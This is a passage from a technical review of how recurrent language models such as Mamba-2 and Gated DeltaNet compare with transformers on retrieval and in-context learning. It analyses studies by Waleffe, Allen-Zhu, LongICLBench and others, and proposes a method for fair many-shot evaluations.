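After the shorter training, five demonstrations raised the transformer's score by 8 points but did not raise the recurrent models' scores. Most of this apparent failure of in-context learning came from the format of the questions. An MMLU prompt normally lists four options, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. Waleffe and colleagues also tried a cloze format, in which the prompt contains only the question and the researchers compare the probabilities of the four full answers. In this format, with five demonstrations, the transformer scored 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The recurrent models had evidently stored as much knowledge as the transformer. Listing the options in the prompt lowered their scores by about 10 points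 and raised the transformer's by 7.

Waleffe and colleagues suspect that the recurrent models had trouble condensing what they knew about each option into a single letter. A third format casts some doubt on this. It lists the options but scores the full text of each answer, so the model doesn't have to pick a letter. Mamba-2 still scored only 30.7%, against 46.6% for the transformer. The recurrent models seem to have a more general difficulty using options that appear in the prompt.

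The gap mostly disappeared in the second pair of models. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was 1.6 points ahead of the transformer without demonstrations and 1.4 points behind with five. These longer runs also used a learning rate three times as high and batches four times as large, so the extra text may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

Demonstrations still raised the transformer's MMLU score more, by 4.4 points compared with 1.5 for the other model. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that transformers may therefore be better at in-context learning. This evidence is weak, because a model that already handles the MMLU format well has less to gain from demonstrations.

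### Phone books and competing needles

Mamba and Mamba-2 did worse than the transformer on the phone-book test, which Waleffe and colleagues borrowed from Jelassi and colleagues. The prompt includes two solved questions before the real one. The transformer was almost perfect up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. More training did not fix the problem, as the Mamba-2 trained on 3.5 trillion tokens still failed on prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens.

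The wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places. The models had therefore kept some information about each entry, but not enough to reproduce it exactly.

Accuracy improved when the prompt named the person before the phone book, but it still fell well before 4,096 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues' recurrent models had scored perfectly when the query came first, probably because they had trained on the task and so learned to discard everything that didn't match. Models trained on ordinary text have little reason to learn this. Waleffe and colleagues expect fine-tuning on phone books to help.

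How much the recurrent model seems to lag depends on how distinctive the target is. Needle tests hide a fact in a long text and ask for it at the end. In the multi-key versions, the text also contains similar facts that the model must not confuse with the target. These are the scores at about 4,000 tokens for the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
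| One needle, version 1 | 100% | 100% |
| One needle, version 2 | 100% | 98% |
| One needle, version 3 | 75.3% | 83% |
| Competing needles, version 1 | 99.5% | 40.3% |
| Competing needles, version 2 | 94% | 13.8% |
| Competing needles, version 3 | 58% | 5.5% |

Someone who ran only the first three tests would have concluded that the architectures retrieve equally well.

### Sixty-four runs

Waleffe and colleagues used the same training settings for every architecture, based on tests with smaller models. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tuned each architecture separately and matched more of the resources. The study includes 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, all trained from scratch on the same collection of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen are transformers, half of them with Canon layers, the four-token convolutions described earlier. The other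 48 are recurrent: Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, each with and without Canon layers. Four of the small transformers were trained on 2 trillion tokens and the rest of the models on 1 trillion.

Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates and then trained every model at the best two or three. A single run with 8 billion parameters cost roughly $100,000, so he varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new random seeds. The transformers are a strong baseline, since the plain 8-billion-parameter version scored 2.5 points higher than a similar transformer that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

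The recurrent models needed more adjustment because their standard designs divide parameters and memory differently. For a model of width $d$, one block of each has the following resources.

| Model | Recurrent parameters | Feed-forward parameters | Numbers in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention, standard | $4d^2$ | $8d^2$ | $256d$ |
| Gated DeltaNet, standard | $6d^2$ | $6d^2$ | $384d$ |
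| Mamba-2, standard (two layers) | All | None | $512d$ |
| All three in the study | $6d^2$ | $6d^2$ | $256d$ |

The largest models have slightly bigger feed-forward layers, with $7d^2$ parameters. Matching changed Mamba-2 the most, because a feed-forward layer replaced every second recurrent layer, which halved the total state. The results for Mamba-2 therefore apply to this variant, although the standard version tested by Waleffe and colleagues had similar trouble with retrieval.

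Allen-Zhu also improved two of the recurrent designs. Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet multiply each channel of their output by a gate, which they compute from the layer's input. The output has $2d$ channels, so the gate needs a matrix of $2d^2$ parameters, a third of the recurrent layer. Allen-Zhu replaced that matrix with the product of two thin ones that meet in only 16 dimensions. Including an offset for each channel, the new gate has

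$$16(d + 2d) + 2d = 50d$$

parameters. At a width of 4,096, this reduces the gate from 33.6 million parameters per layer to about 205,000, and the rest of the layer gets the savings. Allen-Zhu found the new versions stronger in preliminary runs that he doesn't report in detail.

Some differences between the transformers and the recurrent models remained:

| Size | Transformer, tokens per text × texts per step | Recurrent model, tokens per text × texts per step |
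|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4,096 × 1,024 | 16,384 × 128 |
| 3 billion | 4,096 × 1,536 | 12,288 × 256 |
| 8 billion | 4,096 × 1,536 | 4,096 × 512 |

The recurrent models used half or a third as many tokens per training step, so they got two or three times as many updates from the same amount of text. At the two smaller sizes, they also got three learning rates instead of two. Allen-Zhu argues that all these differences favour the recurrent models. That is plausible for the extra updates and learning rates, but the effect of longer training texts is harder to predict. At 8 billion parameters, the texts were equally long, so their length can't matter there.

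### Parity on standard benchmarks

The next table gives the results for models with 8 billion parameters. The first column of scores averages 13 standard benchmarks, including MMLU. The last column averages 12 scores on questions about a passage in the prompt.

| Model | Standard benchmarks | MMLU | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Transformer with Canon layers | 67.7 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
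| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Mamba-2 with Canon layers | 67.2 | 61.6 | 60.4 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Gated linear attention with Canon layers | 68.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 63.1 | 61.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers | 68.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 |

All the recurrent models beat the plain transformer on the standard benchmarks. Gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet also lead the transformer by 0.3 to 0.8 points at all three model sizes when every model has Canon layers. Leads this small are best treated as ties. Allen-Zhu took each model's best score on each task across its learning rates, so one row of results can combine scores from several runs, and a model with three learning rates had more chances at a high score than one with two.

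On MMLU without demonstrations, Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 was 9 points behind the transformer after 1.1 trillion tokens, but Allen-Zhu's was a point ahead of the plain transformer after a trillion. The two studies used different text, learning rates and versions of Mamba-2, any of which could explain the difference. But a recurrent design evidently does not make the early gap unavoidable.

Allen-Zhu ran all 13 benchmarks without demonstrations, so the parity is not evidence about in-context learning. It mostly reflects knowledge stored in the weights, where recurrent models may have an advantage. In Part 4.1, the companion study with much smaller models, Allen-Zhu trained networks on invented biographies, showing each biography 100 times. With Canon layers in every model, the recurrent models stored about 40% more information per parameter than the transformers. A benchmark average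 that rewards stored knowledge can therefore hide that a model is weak at using information in the prompt.

The last column of the table shows some of that weakness. At each of the three sizes, even the plain transformer beats every recurrent model on questions about a passage. The passages fit within the training length. Half of the scores come from prompts that contain the passage and question twice, a format that helps recurrent models.

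### Birth years in unrelated text

To isolate retrieval, Allen-Zhu designed a test with five statements such as "Ann was born in the year of 1987", but with random full names. Unrelated Wikipedia text separates the statements, and the model then has to complete the sentence about the first person. Picking one of the five years at random would score 20%. Here are the results for the largest models, with 1,000 prompts at each length:

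| Unrelated tokens | Transformers, 8 billion | Recurrent models, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | 68.2% or less |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | 50.2% or less |

With 500 tokens of unrelated text, every recurrent model scored below both transformers of its size. The lowest score was 72.5%, from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu's conclusion that recurrent models can't retrieve reliably from 500 tokens fits the weakest small models well but seems too strong for the largest ones, which answered about 95% of questions or more correctly. The results at 2,000 tokens are stronger evidence against recurrent models, because none scored above 73.3% even though all had trained on texts of at least 4,000 tokens.

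Two individual runs show how little the standard benchmarks reveal about retrieval from context. At the same learning rate, the 8-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers averaged 67.9 on the benchmarks and the transformer with Canon layers 67.1. When the context included 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the Gated DeltaNet found the right year 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%.

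The state has enough space for such facts, as explained earlier, but Allen-Zhu thinks the models are slow to learn to keep them there while other text passes through. A transformer doesn't have to learn this, since it keeps every token. He leaves open whether much longer training, perhaps on 10 trillion tokens, would close the gap.

The delta rule, which should reduce interference between stored facts, made no consistent difference. These are the scores with 2,000 unrelated tokens when both models had Canon layers:

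| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 48.3% | 71.4% | 66.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.9% | 54.9% | 68.2% |

As in the earlier study, a test with a single needle did not reveal the problem. All the models scored at least 99.4% when they had to find a "special magic number" in 500 tokens. The sentence containing that number stands out from the text around it, which may help a model learn to keep it, whereas a birth year looks like any other detail in an encyclopedia.

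Results were more mixed on BabiLong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning questions in long stretches of irrelevant text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the plain transformer scored 36.0 and every recurrent model did slightly better. At 8 billion, the transformer with Canon layers led the best recurrent model by 55.3 to 44.8. Scores on this test are noisy and low overall.

The transformers' advantage on birth years also depends on the input staying within their training length. With 5,000 unrelated tokens, the plain transformers scored between 0% and 2.6%, and the best recurrent models beat them. Transformers with Canon layers, which also use less positional encoding, still scored between 26.7% and 70.2%.

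### A question that needs two lookups

Allen-Zhu then made the question slightly harder. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987, without writing any intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

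No model was reliable, even with no unrelated text. The recurrent models and the smaller transformers stayed within 5 points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model that could rule out one of the three years and then guessed would also score 50%, so even the best models may have solved only part of the task.

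The test therefore can't rank the architectures. It also suggests that retrieval isn't the models' only limit, because all of them could find a directly stated year in a prompt of this length.

Differences do appear when models are trained directly on the skill. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu trained models with up to about 100 million parameters to follow chains of links. For example, given the shuffled links "b → d, a → b, d → a", the model might have to name the item two steps after "a", which is "d". With Canon layers in every model, transformers learned to follow chains of 8 steps in one version of the task and 16 in another, while recurrent models learned to follow about 4 in both.

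The recurrent models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two steps, and small errors accumulate. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 4 lookups succeeds 81% of the time and a chain of 16 only 44%. Storage was again not the problem, since in one version the links contained fewer than 1,700 bits and Mamba-2's state had about 1.2 million numbers. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the experiment shows that the recurrent models learned more slowly, not that they could never follow longer chains.

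### Why smaller runs missed most differences

Academic researchers often compare architectures by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu did this in Part 4.1 and found that most differences between architectures were too small to distinguish from random variation. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 on BoolQ, 8 on SWDE and 9 on FDA. In the larger study, architectures mostly differ by about one point on the benchmark average.

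Suppose a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the averages of two architectures, each trained $n$ times, then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} .$$

With one run of each architecture, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 1.4 points, so a true lead of 1 point can easily disappear or reverse in the results. Each architecture needs eight runs for that lead to be twice the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores. At 8 billion parameters, those sixteen runs would cost about $1.6 million.

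Some tests were also too hard for models of this size. All the models scored between 30% and 36% on the two-lookup question, so any difference in their potential to learn the skill was not visible.

The retrieval gap was large enough to appear even in the small runs. Transformers did better than recurrent models at finding facts in documents and web pages, and at finding a birth year in a text of 500 tokens or fewer. The small runs therefore left uncertainty mainly about differences on the standard benchmarks.

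Part 4.2 used at least ten times as much text, and the text was of higher quality, so we can't tell whether quantity or quality made the differences measurable. Allen-Zhu warns that when two architectures score within a point of each other, the experiment may be unable to distinguish them. The warning also applies to the small leads in Part 4.2, which did not repeat runs with different seeds. During training, a model's MMLU score fluctuated by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. Patterns that recur across sizes and learning rates are more reliable than any single lead.

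### How short convolutions changed the ranking

One such pattern is the effect of Canon layers on the recurrent models, which earlier sections described at 1.3 billion parameters. These models already had a short convolution inside each recurrent layer, and Allen-Zhu added convolutions at three other places in each block. This table gives the average on the 13 benchmarks before and after the addition.

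| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

Gated linear attention has the simplest memory update of the three. Without Canon layers, it was behind Gated DeltaNet at every size, but it caught up once both had them, and their training losses became almost identical. Because the two models were trained on the same batches in the same order, even the small rises and falls in their loss curves lined up. Canon layers lowered the training loss most for gated linear attention and least for Mamba-2 at every size and learning rate.

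This supports Allen-Zhu's view that the delta rule mainly mixes neighbouring tokens, though the evidence is strongest for the smallest models. Gated DeltaNet's original lead over gated linear attention shrank from 1.1 points to 0.7 and then 0.4 as the models grew, so at 8 billion parameters there was little of the lead left to explain. Even with Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet kept a 1-point lead on MMLU at that size.

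In the smaller runs of Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu also removed the recurrent layers' built-in convolutions. This hurt Mamba-2, as it had in the artificial tasks, but hardly affected Gated DeltaNet. So the delta rule may be able to substitute for a convolution on ordinary text.

None of this solved the retrieval problem. A four-token convolution can link a name to the words right after it, but the recurrent state still has to carry the year across 2,000 tokens.

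### Repeated word pairs as an independent check

In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) used a different kind of measurement and also found that a recurrent model loses track of distant text. The paper compares a new type of attention with ordinary transformers and Gated DeltaNet. The largest models had around 800 million parameters and trained on about 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. Brösamle then extended the context of the transformers and Gated DeltaNet from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens by training them on another billion tokens of longer texts.

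The test uses token pairs that occur twice in a document but rarely in the training data, similar to those in *Zoology*. Brösamle also recorded the distance between the two occurrences and measured the loss again after replacing the earlier one with random tokens. The difference between the two losses shows how much the model benefits from the earlier occurrence.

The transformer predicted the repeated tokens well even at long distances, while Gated DeltaNet got much worse as the distance grew. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrence lowered Gated DeltaNet's loss by only 0.7 nats. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, this means that the earlier occurrence typically multiplied that probability by

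$$e^{0.7} \approx 2 .$$

For Brösamle's own model, the reduction was 2.1 nats, a factor of about 8. Gated DeltaNet therefore retained only a little information from the distant text.

This check has the advantage of using ordinary documents, with no artificial question at the end. But its models were much smaller than Allen-Zhu's and were trained on far less text, which clearly matters for some tests. Brösamle's Gated DeltaNet failed the easiest needle test at long contexts, while Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter version scored 100% on it at 8,000 tokens. Brösamle also had an interest in showing that the new attention outperforms Gated DeltaNet, though the context extension clearly improved Gated DeltaNet's recall and worsened the new model's. Brösamle therefore tested the new model without the extension.

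Overall prediction loss is a poor guide to how well a model predicts repeated pairs. When Brösamle trained a 77-million-parameter version of the new model on five times as much text, its overall loss improved, but its predictions of repeated pairs got worse at every distance.

### Finding a fact is not the same as learning a rule

In all these retrieval tests, the answer is already in the prompt. The correct birth year appears next to the name the question asks about, and the model only has to copy a repeated word pair. Learning from demonstrations is different when the query is new. For example, a prompt may contain labelled messages from bank customers, but usually not the message to be classified, so the model has to work out what the messages with each label have in common.

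A large gap in retrieval doesn't imply an equally large gap in learning from examples. In experiments by Park and colleagues, Mamba compared better with transformers on regression than on recall. Retrieval probably matters most when only one or two of the demonstrations resemble the query.

Of the two large studies, the one by Waleffe and colleagues came closest to testing this, in a small part of its evaluation. On TREC, where the model labels a question by type after seeing labelled examples in the prompt, the Mamba-2 trained on 3.5 trillion tokens scored 54% and the transformer 68%. On a version of TriviaQA with demonstrations, they scored 77.8 and 83.7. But the prompts averaged 7,100 tokens for TREC and 12,300 for TriviaQA, while both models had trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. The gap could come from how well the models learn from examples or from how they handle prompts longer than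 their training texts. The study also gives no scores without demonstrations, which would show how much the examples helped.

Allen-Zhu used demonstrations only in a side experiment, adding three worked examples to the two-lookup question. They made no noticeable difference.

Neither study varied the number of demonstrations while using labels the models couldn't already know from pretraining. Other researchers can't easily run that test on Allen-Zhu's models, because only the 16 transformers have public weights. They would have to retrain the 48 recurrent models.

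## What happens as the number of demonstrations grows?

Both transformer and recurrent language models usually improve with the first few demonstrations, and then their scores level off or fall. Nobody has established whether recurrent models stop improving sooner, because the published tests do not separate the benefit of extra examples from the effects of longer prompts, different training data and different prompt formats.

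### Three ways of counting shots

The same number of shots can mean very different numbers of examples. Wang and colleagues count each example as one shot, so their largest prompts, with 32 shots, contain 32 examples. Zhang and Bottou count one example from every class as one shot, so a 32-shot prompt for Banking77, which has 77 classes, would contain 2,464 examples.

Researchers who train small models from scratch often count demonstrations by position in the training sequence. Lee and colleagues trained on sequences of 32 examples and computed the loss at each one. The prediction for the tenth example is nine-shot, so each sequence covers every shot count from 0 to 31.

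The same method works for ordinary text, with tokens in place of examples. In *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025), attention restricted to the latest 32 tokens stopped improving after about 100 tokens of context, while linear attention with the same amount of memory kept improving up to 1,024. This comparison matches memory but measures text prediction rather than learning from labelled examples.

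When a shot means one example per class, even a one-shot prompt is long. The next table uses Zhang and Bottou's average example lengths. Its last three columns show how many complete shots fit into common training lengths, with some room left for instructions and the query.

| Dataset | Tokens in one shot | Fit in 2,048 | Fit in 4,096 | Fit in 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 × 24 = 1,848 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
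| TacRED | 41 × 77 = 3,157 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GoEmotions | 28 × 26 = 728 | 2 | 5 | 44 |

Real prompts can be longer than the averages above suggest. For five examples per class from Banking77, those averages give 9,240 tokens, but *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 14,000. The total depends on the tokenizer and the words around each example, so researchers should report the measured length.

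Drawing examples at random, without balancing the classes, also limits a model's accuracy. If all 77 classes are equally common, 77 random examples cover only about 63% of them, and covering every class takes 379 examples on average. With anonymous labels, a model can't learn the label of a class it hasn't seen, so its accuracy with 77 random examples can't be much above 63%.

### Several things change at once

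Going from one to four examples per class on Banking77 gives a model four times as much evidence, but it also lengthens the prompt from 1,848 to 7,392 tokens, which is longer than the sequences many models were trained on.

As demonstrations are added, the useful example may or may not get further from the query. Suppose the prompt consists of complete rounds, each with one example from every class. The latest example of the right class is always in the last round, about 924 tokens back on average. But the example most similar to the query could be in any round, and with four rounds it is 3,696 tokens back on average. A model with a short memory can score reasonably well using only the last round, but its accuracy won't improve as rounds are added. To gain from the earlier rounds, it has to use examples from further back or combine examples as they arrive.

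*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes tasks where models mainly need to find similar examples from tasks where they need all the examples. On the first kind, all the models tested improved up to about 16,000 tokens, and most had trouble beyond 32,000. On the second kind, many struggled with as few as 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A single average across many-shot tasks can therefore combine two different trends.

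If a benchmark adds demonstrations to fill longer prompts, it can't separate the effect of more demonstrations from the effect of a longer prompt. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fills prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with balanced examples from five classification datasets. If accuracy stays flat as the prompt grows, the added examples may have taught the model nothing, or their benefit may have cancelled the harm from the extra length. One advantage of the design is that the labels are numbers, which don't reveal what the classes mean. Yen and colleagues also tested 59 models on seven kinds of long-context task and found low correlations between them, so a model that is good at finding a planted fact may not be good at learning from many demonstrations.

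Accuracy can also decline for reasons other than exceeding the training length. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with sentences about a happy or sad girl, Hyena's accuracy rose and then fell as they added examples, even though all the prompts were well within the lengths it had seen in training.

### What LongICLBench measured

Li and colleagues ran one of the few many-shot tests that included recurrent language models. They tested 15 models on six datasets with 28 to 174 classes, using one to five rounds of demonstrations. For each dataset, all models saw the same examples and answered the same 500 questions, spread evenly over the classes. These are some of the F1 scores (precision and recall combined, on a scale from 0 to 100) on TacRED.

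| Model | Training length | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-5 (recurrent) | 4K | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion (recurrent) | 2K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, long-context version | 32K | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 32K | 29.6 | 27.2 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7 billion | 32K | 38.7 | 47.3 | 45.2 | 43.6 | 40.6 |
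| Mistral, 7 billion | 32K | 53.3 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 48.0 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Not public | 74.4 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 84.2 |

Zhang and Bottou reproduce four of these rows (RWKV-5, Mamba, Qwen and Mistral) and write that models with compressed memories "just don't work at all" here, which they give as a reason for leaving recurrent models out of their own comparison. The rest of the table makes that conclusion doubtful. The Llama 2 model, a transformer, did no better than RWKV-5 on TacRED, yet it reached 77.2% on Banking77 with five rounds.

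The recurrent models differed from the transformers in more than architecture. Mamba had less than half as many parameters as most of the open transformers, and its training texts were 2,000 tokens long, while one round of TacRED took about 4,000. Li and colleagues don't specify any model's training data. They also describe RWKV-5 inconsistently, listing it with 3 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in others, and with a training length of 1,000 tokens in some results and 4,000 in the rest.

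RWKV-5's results on Banking77 suggest that training length mattered. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% with one round of demonstrations to 21.2% with two, at about 4,000 tokens, then fell to 0.4% with three, at about 7,000 tokens. If the model's state had simply been filling up, accuracy would more likely have declined gradually than collapsed just beyond the training length.

Training length can't explain Mamba's zeros on GoEmotions, where one round took only 800 tokens. Those zeros are too low to be failures of learning alone. With 500 questions spread evenly over 28 classes, a model that always gave the same label would get about 18 right, or 3.6%. The chance that random labels would all be wrong is

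$$\left(\tfrac{27}{28}\right)^{500} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 80 million. Mamba must almost always have produced something other than a correctly formatted label. Three transformers (Gemma, InternLM2 and another version of Llama 2) also scored zero on GoEmotions with every number of rounds. Most of these were base models without instruction tuning, and they had to write the label exactly as it appeared in the examples.

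The zeros could therefore reflect the models' size, training data, training length or trouble with the format, as well as the recurrence. Pythia would have been a better control for Mamba because it is a transformer family trained on the same text collection. Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 scored 54% on TREC with prompts well beyond its training length, so state-space models don't always fail on such prompts.

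The declines among transformers are easier to interpret, because some of them happened within the training length. Mistral lost 11 points on TacRED between one and five rounds, and the longest prompts had only about 18,000 tokens. On Banking77, Claude 3 Opus fell from 62.6% with two rounds to 26.0% with five. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that more examples don't always help, even when a model keeps every token in a cache.

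The hardest dataset, Discovery, isn't useful for ranking the models because only Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly beat guessing. It scored 14% after one round of demonstrations and less after more rounds. Discovery has 174 classes, and one round takes about 10,000 tokens. A BERT model fine-tuned on the task reached 87%.

### Order, format and label wording

The order of the examples can matter more than the architecture. Li and colleagues compared a random order with one that grouped the examples by class, using three rounds of TacRED (123 examples).

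| Model | Random order | Grouped by class |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| Mistral | 51.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 38.9 | 35.6 |
| RWKV-5 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The prompts in both columns had the same evidence and length but differed in how far the nearest useful example was from the query. When three examples of a class are scattered at random, the last one is on average a quarter of the prompt away from the query, compared with about half when they are grouped. Mistral and InternLM2 did well only on the classes at the end of the grouped prompts, which suggests that they relied mostly on recent examples. A study that used only grouped prompts could thus have ranked Mistral far below ChatGLM3, while one that used only random orders would have ranked it above.

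Small details of the format matter too. Zhang and Bottou tried four prompts for each task, separating text and label with either a space or a line break, with or without shuffling the examples within each shot. They reported the best score of the four for each number of shots. This keeps an unlucky format from lowering a model's score, but it also raises the scores if researchers choose the prompt using the test questions. Zhang and Bottou don't describe using separate questions to make the choice.

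The size of this bias depends on how much the scores vary between prompts. If four scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the variation is roughly normal, the best one is expected to be

$$1.03\,\sigma$$

above the average. A model whose scores vary by 1 point gains 1 point from the selection, and a model whose scores vary by 5 gains about 5. Giving both models the same four prompts therefore doesn't make the selection neutral, because it favours the more sensitive model. Choosing again at each number of shots can also hide dips in the curve.

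The wording of the labels affects scoring as well as difficulty. Wang and colleagues take the model's answer to be the option whose first token has the highest probability. That works for "hate" and "neutral", but it can't distinguish "card arrival" from "card linking" or "class 1" from "class 2" if they share a first token. Comparing the probabilities of whole labels avoids this problem but requires a correction for length, since every extra token lowers the probability.

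### Tests of recurrent and hybrid models since 2025

There are still few matched many-shot tests of recurrent and hybrid language models. Wang and colleagues' comparison of public models comes closest, but the models were trained on different data, and even 32 examples would cover fewer than half of the classes in Banking77.

Most studies with better-matched training have not tested the effect of adding demonstrations. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares a transformer with pure and hybrid linear-attention models trained on the same collection of text, at sizes of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters and with several ratios of linear to full attention, but all its tests are zero-shot. Zhang and Bottou plotted matched curves for a non-transformer, but their associative-memory network stores every key-value pair, so the curves don't show how more examples affect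 a model with a fixed-size state.

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found that which architecture does better can depend on whether the models were trained on long texts. They compared two kinds of hybrid with up to a billion parameters. Both had some full-attention layers. The remaining layers used linear attention in one kind and windowed attention, which covers only the latest 128 tokens, in the other. After training on 4,000-token texts, the hybrids with windowed attention did better on longer texts. After another 5 billion tokens of training on 32,000-token texts, the hybrids with linear attention did better. Liu and colleagues measured retrieval, tracking of changing facts and text prediction, not learning from examples, but a many-shot test with 32,000-token prompts could easily show the same reversal.

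A fixed-size memory can apparently hold much of what a transformer learns from dozens of examples. In *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small state-space models to compress 50 to 75 demonstrations into a small, fixed number of keys and values. A transformer then answered queries from these instead of the demonstrations, and its output scores differed by less than 0.7% from its scores with the full prompt. But the state-space models had learned to imitate the transformer's cache, so a recurrent language model trained only on text may not learn to produce such a compact summary. A small average difference in scores also doesn't guarantee the same answers.

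The number of examples may also matter less than what they cover. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested a recurrent model with 150 million parameters on visual puzzles in which it had to infer a rule from a few solved grids. One rule was to sort coloured bars by height. When the examples had at most four bars, the model solved none of 24 puzzles with eight bars. When one example had eight bars, it solved 13 of the same 24, with two attempts allowed for each. The study included no matched transformer, so the result doesn't show whether recurrent models depend on coverage more than transformers do.

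### How to run a fair shot sweep

A fair test of how performance changes with the number of demonstrations would compare a transformer and a recurrent model trained on the same text, including texts at least as long as the longest prompt. Banking77 with anonymous labels would be a suitable task. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples per class, the prompts would have about 1,848 to 29,568 tokens, which fits within a training length of 32,768.

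The example sets should be nested, so that the two-shot prompt contains all the examples from the one-shot prompt plus one more per class. Otherwise, a change in score could come from a luckier choice of examples. The choice matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the effect of one demonstration often depends on which others are in the prompt. If scores at each shot count vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between example sets, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores at two shot counts, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of

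$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} .$$

With $\sigma = 4$ points, this is 5.7 points for unrelated sets. If nesting raises the correlation to 0.8, it falls to 2.5 points.

Both models should get the same sets of demonstrations, each in the same several random orders. Researchers should choose the prompt format on separate questions and keep it fixed at every number of demonstrations. They should also report how often each model writes something that isn't a valid label, which would have made the zero scores in LongICLBench much easier to interpret.

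Padding some prompts with unrelated text is necessary to separate the effect of more demonstrations from the effect of a longer prompt. Four kinds of prompt are enough to do this. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Prompt | Examples per class | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: examples only | 1 | 1,848 | 40% |
| B: padding, then examples | 1 | 29,568 | 34% |
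| C: examples, then padding | 1 | 29,568 | 22% |
| D: examples only | 16 | 29,568 | 46% |

An ordinary sweep would compare only A and D and find a gain of 6 points. From A to B, the longer prompt lowered the score by 6 points, even though the examples were still next to the query. D is as long as B but has 16 times as many examples, which raised the score by 12 points. From B to C, the score fell another 12 points because the model had to retain the examples across other text. Two models could have the same scores on A and D but differ widely on B and C.

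The padding should be ordinary text. Repeating the examples would add no new evidence but could still raise both models' scores, as reading the prompt twice did in experiments by Arora and colleagues. Random tokens could disrupt a model simply because they are unlike anything in its training data.

Finally, the researchers should plot the whole curve for each model, including the score with no demonstrations, and mark the training length on it. The uncertainty at each point comes from both the examples and the test questions. With $S$ example sets, $N$ questions and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is roughly

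$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

With five example sets, 500 questions, an accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation across sets of $\sigma = 4$ points, the standard error of a model's accuracy is 2.9 points. Using 20 sets lowers it only to 2.4, while using 2,000 questions with the original five sets lowers it to 2.1. Because both models answer the same questions after the same examples, researchers can estimate the gap between them more precisely by computing it separately for each example set and question. They should do this at every number of shots, since the model that leads with one example per class may trail with sixteen.

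## Do associative-memory networks learn from examples better than transformers?

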